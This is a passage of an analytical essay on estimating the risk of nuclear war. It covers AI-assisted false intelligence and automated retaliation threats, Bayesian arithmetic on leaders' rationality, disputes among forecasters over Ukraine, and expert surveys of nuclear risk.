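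Slovic and Lin also worry about the speed and volume of AI output. In a hypothetical exercise they describe, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as a sign of hostile preparations. The official now has a new reason for fear and perhaps little time to look for an innocent explanation. Slovic and Lin want institutions to restrain leaders even when AI adds to the pressure to act.

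In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the American military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military had used AI in producing the report and began planning a response.

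Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats this as a narrow escape from war. That seems too strong, because American and Chinese leaders would still have had several chances to stop. But Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, draws a fair lesson from it. People who want a human in control usually imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, who doubted his computer. Here, people were in control throughout and still began to act on the false report.

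AI might also prevent such mistakes. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information. The benefit depends on whether officers keep questioning the results. Suppose a warning system gives ten false alarms in a decade and officers catch nine of them. A better system gives only two, but officers trust it more and catch only one. In both cases, one false alarm gets through.

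### Threats that a computer would carry out

In theory, automatic retaliation solves the credibility paradox, and it could also help a leader frighten an opponent into backing down. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people find threats more believable when they would be carried out automatically.

In September 2023, researchers asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or another European country if NATO attacked his troops with missiles or aircraft. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

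Respondents who read about the automatic system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing his red line (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent). The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 other citizens and with 117 members of Parliament. They found some support for their theory each time, but they call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

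The scenario also removed the hardest problem for anyone making such a threat, which is convincing the opponent that the system is on. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Russia had turned it on, whereas in a real crisis an opponent would have to guess.

The guess would matter because a rational leader has good reason to bluff. With the usual invented stakes, winning the dispute is worth 100 and nuclear war is worth minus 10,000. If the system is on and the opponent crosses the line, the computer launches. Even if the system never makes a mistake, turning it on is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least about a 99 per cent chance that the opponent will give way. In the British experiment, at least 42 per cent of respondents supported crossing the line in both versions. A rational leader facing an opponent like that would announce the system but leave it off, and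 an opponent who understood this would have less reason to believe the announcement.

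## How should doubt about leaders' rationality change estimates of nuclear risk?

A small doubt about leaders' rationality should raise an estimate of nuclear risk a lot, because a few dangerous leaders may account for most of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent if the leaders of the nuclear powers are all reasonable, and 10 per cent if one of them is not. A forecaster who is 99 per cent sure that they are all reasonable should put the risk at

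0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199%

The remaining 1 per cent of doubt has doubled the estimate. Larger doubts soon make the risk from reasonable leaders almost irrelevant:

| Chance that a leader is unreasonable | Yearly risk of nuclear war | Share of the risk due to unreasonable leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | none |
| 1% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 84% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 92% |

Even proof that rational leaders never start a nuclear war would lower the risk in the second row only from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. To justify a lower estimate, a forecaster has to argue that dangerous leaders are rarer than that row assumes, or that their officers would stop them, as Waltz expected. If the objection from conflict is right, doubt about leaders' rationality should also be greater in a crisis than in a quiet year.

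### What eighty years without nuclear war prove

The obvious reply is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war for over eighty years. But quite high risks could easily have produced the same record:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 85% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 favours a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by only about two to one. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1945 should now give the higher figure a 33 per cent chance. The absence of war is much stronger evidence against an average yearly risk of 5 per cent or more.

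The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is very weak evidence about whether the 1 per cent doubt was justified, since the chance of such a record is 92 per cent without the doubt and 85 per cent with it. The record almost rules out the view that leaders in general are dangerous enough to cause a 10 per cent risk every year. But if a dangerous leader holds power in one year out of a hundred, we would expect less than one such year since 1945, and it would probably have passed peacefully. The good behaviour of past leaders is also limited evidence about the next one.

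### Only survivors can count the years

If 1,000 worlds like ours each had a 1 per cent yearly risk of a war that kills everybody, about 450 of them would still have people after 80 years, and all of those people would look back on 80 years of peace. People in much safer worlds would see the same thing. If a peaceful record is the only kind anyone could see, then seeing one is no evidence of safety. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

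The effect is weaker because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Suppose a war kills half the population. After 80 years, about 62 per cent of the people alive in worlds with a 1 per cent annual risk would have a peaceful record, compared with 96 per cent in worlds with a 0.1 per cent risk. A peaceful record would still favour the lower risk, but by about 1.6 to one instead of two to one. A single weapon on a battlefield would leave nearly everybody alive, so the effect barely weakens the evidence from the fact that no country has used even one.

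Some philosophers reject the argument even for wars that kill everyone. They count our existence as evidence of safety because more people are alive in the safer worlds, and this restores the full two-to-one ratio. The dispute is unresolved, but even a two-to-one ratio is weak evidence.

### Estimates from inside a crisis

Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy knew he did not want a war, so his guess must have been largely about Khrushchev and events neither of them controlled. If the chance was one in three, that crisis alone added about 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk, averaged over eighty years.

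Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that in 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50 per cent chance of Putin ordering tactical nuclear strikes if Ukraine encircled his troops in Kherson. Bunn gives the same figure for a threat to Crimea. The agencies did not assume that Putin was mad. According to prospect theory, a leader who is about to lose an army will gamble.

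The estimate also affected policy. Biden spoke of "Armageddon", and his officials began warning Moscow about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, his secretary of state, later said that even a rise in the chance of nuclear use from 5 to 15 per cent was extremely serious. He acknowledged that such fears were part of the reason America was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

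### Would limited nuclear use stay limited?

In March 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) asked whether people should leave major cities because of the war in Ukraine. Eight forecasters with excellent track records estimated the risk of staying in London, and the group concluded that it was too low to justify leaving. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear-policy specialist at the think tank New America, then went through the forecast step by step and gave his own figures:

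| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia kills someone within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, a well-informed resident has failed to escape | 25% | 70% |
| If so, a resident still in central London dies | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of dying within the month by staying | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic's result is about 15 times higher. The two sides nearly agree on how likely a nuclear war is to start, and they disagree most about whether it would spread to London. Scoblic objected that 18 per cent is a confident answer to a question strategists have argued over since the early Cold War. Russian doctrine calls for strikes on political centres, and leaders would have to decide quickly, while angry. He also quoted General John Hyten, the commander of America's nuclear forces, who said in 2018 that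 the annual exercise "ends the same way every time", with global nuclear war.

Two members of Samotsvety replied that a hard question need not have an answer near 50 per cent. A nuclear war might be a single accident, stay in Ukraine, stay in Europe or reach London, and someone who knew nothing more would give each outcome 25 per cent. They lowered the figure for London to 18 per cent because both sides would want to avoid losing London and Moscow. Scoblic answered that anyone can make escalation look unlikely by dividing containment into more and more outcomes. He was right, and without that division their estimate rests on both sides wanting to avoid those losses, which is the reassurance argument applied to leaders who have already begun a nuclear war.

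They also disagreed about how to average estimates. Scoblic had started from an estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez of 0.38 per cent a year for a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. The forecasters said that she should have used a geometric mean, which gives extreme estimates less weight and would have produced 0.13 per cent. The choice of average can remove the effect of doubt about leaders. If 99 forecasters say 0.1 per cent and one says 10 per cent, the ordinary average is 0.2 per cent, but the geometric mean is about 0.105 and the median is 0.1. The lower figures are better if the hundredth forecaster has made a mistake, but they leave out about half the risk if that forecast reflects a real 1 per cent chance of a dangerous leader.

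Samotsvety published new estimates in October 2022 and corrected them a day later after finding an error in how it had combined the forecasts. It recommended leaving London if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

### One in six

The physicist Max Tegmark made a much higher estimate that month, putting the risk of a major nuclear war at one in six. In an online post, Tegmark (2022) multiplied three probabilities: a 30 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, an 80 per cent chance that NATO would then attack Russian forces with conventional weapons, and a 70 per cent chance that this would escalate to all-out nuclear war. The product is 16.8 per cent.

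Tegmark treated Putin as instrumentally rational. He thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that Putin would accept outright defeat without using nuclear weapons first, because defeat would almost certainly lead to his overthrow and then to prison or death. He thought the West was equally unlikely to let Russia keep everything it had annexed. He therefore expected both sides to keep escalating.

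Readers disputed the claim about what defeat would mean for Putin. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after failing to defeat Iran and again after losing Kuwait, and North Korea's government survived the Korean War. Tegmark pointed to the Argentine junta, which fell after losing the Falklands. One reader guessed that Putin would run a 20 per cent risk of losing power if he agreed to return to the pre-war lines, and perhaps 50 per cent if he tried to start a nuclear war with NATO. On those figures, a leader who cares only about staying in power should accept defeat.

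Tegmark said he would consider lowering his 30 per cent estimate. Forecasters on Metaculus had recently put the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine at 5 to 9 per cent. Using their figures instead would lower his overall estimate from one in six to about 3 to 5 per cent.

### A foolish test and a suicidal war

Metaculus (2022) had also questioned 13 of its best forecasters in March. They gave a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia before 2023 a 0.35 per cent chance. They thought a false alarm was a more likely cause than deliberate escalation, having counted at least two serious false alarms in fifty years.

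Their doubts about Putin's judgement mattered more for a smaller step, such as a nuclear test. They generally considered a test irrational, but gave an 11 per cent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon somewhere, most likely as a demonstration. They suspected that Putin's advisers did not dare to question him, and he already seemed to have underestimated how much Russia would lose by invading Ukraine. In the quantal response model, too, leaders are much more likely to make a survivable mistake than a suicidal one.

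A comment on Scoblic's article used a longer list of 16 close calls, none of which ended in a detonation, to estimate a risk of 1.4 per cent a year. The calculation assumes about a one-in-seventeen chance that the next close call ends in a detonation. A much smaller chance fits the list better. If each close call had a one-in-500 chance of ending in a detonation, 16 in a row without one would be 97 per cent likely, compared with 38 per cent at one in seventeen.

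### How the forecasts turned out

Russia did not detonate a nuclear weapon in 2022, and no country has used one in war since. Russia withdrew from Kherson, so the condition in Woodward's account was never met. Metaculus's forecasters had also given a 35 per cent chance that Russia would place nuclear weapons in Belarus before 2023. Russia had not done so by then, but it moved some there later.

The absence of an all-out war supports the low estimates only very slightly. Tegmark's estimate implied an 83 per cent chance of no such war, and the Metaculus forecasters' estimate implied 99.65 per cent. If we treat both as forecasts of the same event, someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Metaculus by about 55 to 45.

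A forecast can also help prevent the event it predicts. If American warnings made Putin more cautious, the danger may have been as great as the intelligence agencies thought, and their estimate would look too high partly because officials acted on it.

Earlier forecasts have the same problem. In 2005 a survey for the American senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and their median answer was 20 per cent. No attack happened in that time, but the median answer had implied an 80 per cent chance of that outcome. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked predictions from 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody can yet check whether specialists are also better at predicting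 nuclear war, and in 1997 the two groups gave almost the same chance of one within fifty years, 29 and 30 per cent.

Forecasters may not see a nuclear attack coming. In Metaculus' *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024* (2021), 87 forecasters gave only a 50 per cent chance that, if a fatal nuclear attack happened, their own site would have put the risk of one above 20 per cent at any time in the week before.

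### Recent estimates

In the largest survey of experts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median was 5 per cent among 110 nuclear experts and 1 per cent among 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent. Spread evenly over the years to 2045, the medians come to roughly 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year.

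Participants with low estimates often wrote that most decision-makers are rational and want to avoid catastrophe. But participants' general views of deterrence had no clear effect on their estimates. Experts who thought that human irrationality and chance could easily make deterrence fail gave somewhat higher estimates than experts who thought it could be robust, while superforecasters showed the opposite pattern. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the mixture example, a 5 per cent doubt multiplies the risk by six, so the participants who doubted deterrence either had other reasons that offset their doubts or did not factor those doubts into their estimates.

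Specific events changed the estimates more. The median expert thought that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would triple the risk of a catastrophe, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. The experts gave Iran a 25 per cent chance of having a bomb by 2030, and thought this would raise the risk by half. They answered before the wars with Iran, and in September 2026 Bunn guessed that the chance of Iran having nuclear weapons within ten years had gone up. Ending the American president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons is the most direct protection against one unreasonable president, but many participants thought it would increase the risk.

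Newer estimates are higher but less careful. In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a 'theory of everything'* (2026), the physicist David Gross puts the risk at 2 per cent a year. He says that experts in the twentieth century estimated 1 per cent, and that the loss of arms control treaties, the spread of nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine have raised the risk. Gross and two other Nobel laureates repeated the warning in July. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026) quotes them as giving civilization a "half-life" of 34 years, which is how long a 2 per cent yearly risk takes to produce an even chance of war. The arithmetic is right, but the 2 per cent is a judgement, and Gross does not explain how he gets that figure from the reasons he lists.

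Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2025 for *Welcome to 2036*. Twenty-two per cent expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, and most of these named Russia. This figure is a share of respondents, not a probability of nuclear use. If every respondent had thought nuclear use 40 per cent likely, none of them would have expected it. More than 40 per cent expected another world war in the same period, so at least 18 per cent must expect a war among great powers in which nobody uses a nuclear weapon. These respondents have a lot of confidence that leaders would show restraint during such a war.

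### How far apart the experts are

The experts disagree far more than their median estimates show. Among Samotsvety's eight forecasters, the highest estimate of the monthly risk of dying in London from nuclear war was about four million times the lowest. To find out whether such gaps are normal, the Carnegie Endowment gathered 36 forecasters, nuclear experts and country specialists for three workshops in 2024. Each group read four imaginary crises in which 25 people had already died. The participants then estimated the chance of escalation through five further thresholds, from 100 more deaths to a nuclear attack on an American state.

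In one crisis with China, participants' estimates for the last threshold differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the average wait for an attack on an American state would be 11 seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. The study found no link between a participant's field and how likely they thought escalation was. James Acton, a nuclear specialist at Carnegie whom Scoblic quotes, says the probability is "so uncertain, I can't even estimate the order of magnitude".

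Part of the gap between estimates comes from multiplying the probabilities of each step. If each of five steps has a 10 per cent chance, the overall chance is one in 100,000, but at 1 per cent each it falls to one in 10 billion. A forecast with several steps therefore needs a range, and Carnegie advises leaders to ask their intelligence agencies for one.

Doubt about leaders is also easiest to overlook when forecasters multiply the chances of successive steps towards war. Suppose all-out war takes five steps, and the same leader decides whether to take each one. Ninety-nine leaders in a hundred take any given step 10 per cent of the time, and the hundredth takes it 80 per cent of the time. The average chance of the first step is 10.7 per cent, and a forecaster who uses that figure for all five steps gets 0.0014 per cent. The correct answer is about 0.33 per cent, more than 200 times higher,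 and nearly all of that risk comes from the hundredth leader. Once a leader has taken four steps, there is a 98 per cent chance that he or she is the dangerous one, and the chance of the fifth step is 78 per cent.

The calculation supports Scoblic against Samotsvety, because leaders who have already exchanged nuclear weapons are less likely to be the cautious kind. But it assumes that a leader who is reckless about a small step is also reckless about a large one. Most of Carnegie's participants seem to have doubted that. In about two-thirds of cases, their figures implied that a nuclear war was most likely to end after the adversary's first regional use, and least likely to reach an American state. They may be right, since a leader who risks using one nuclear weapon can still be terrified of a war involving a thousand, but this is untested because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear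 war.
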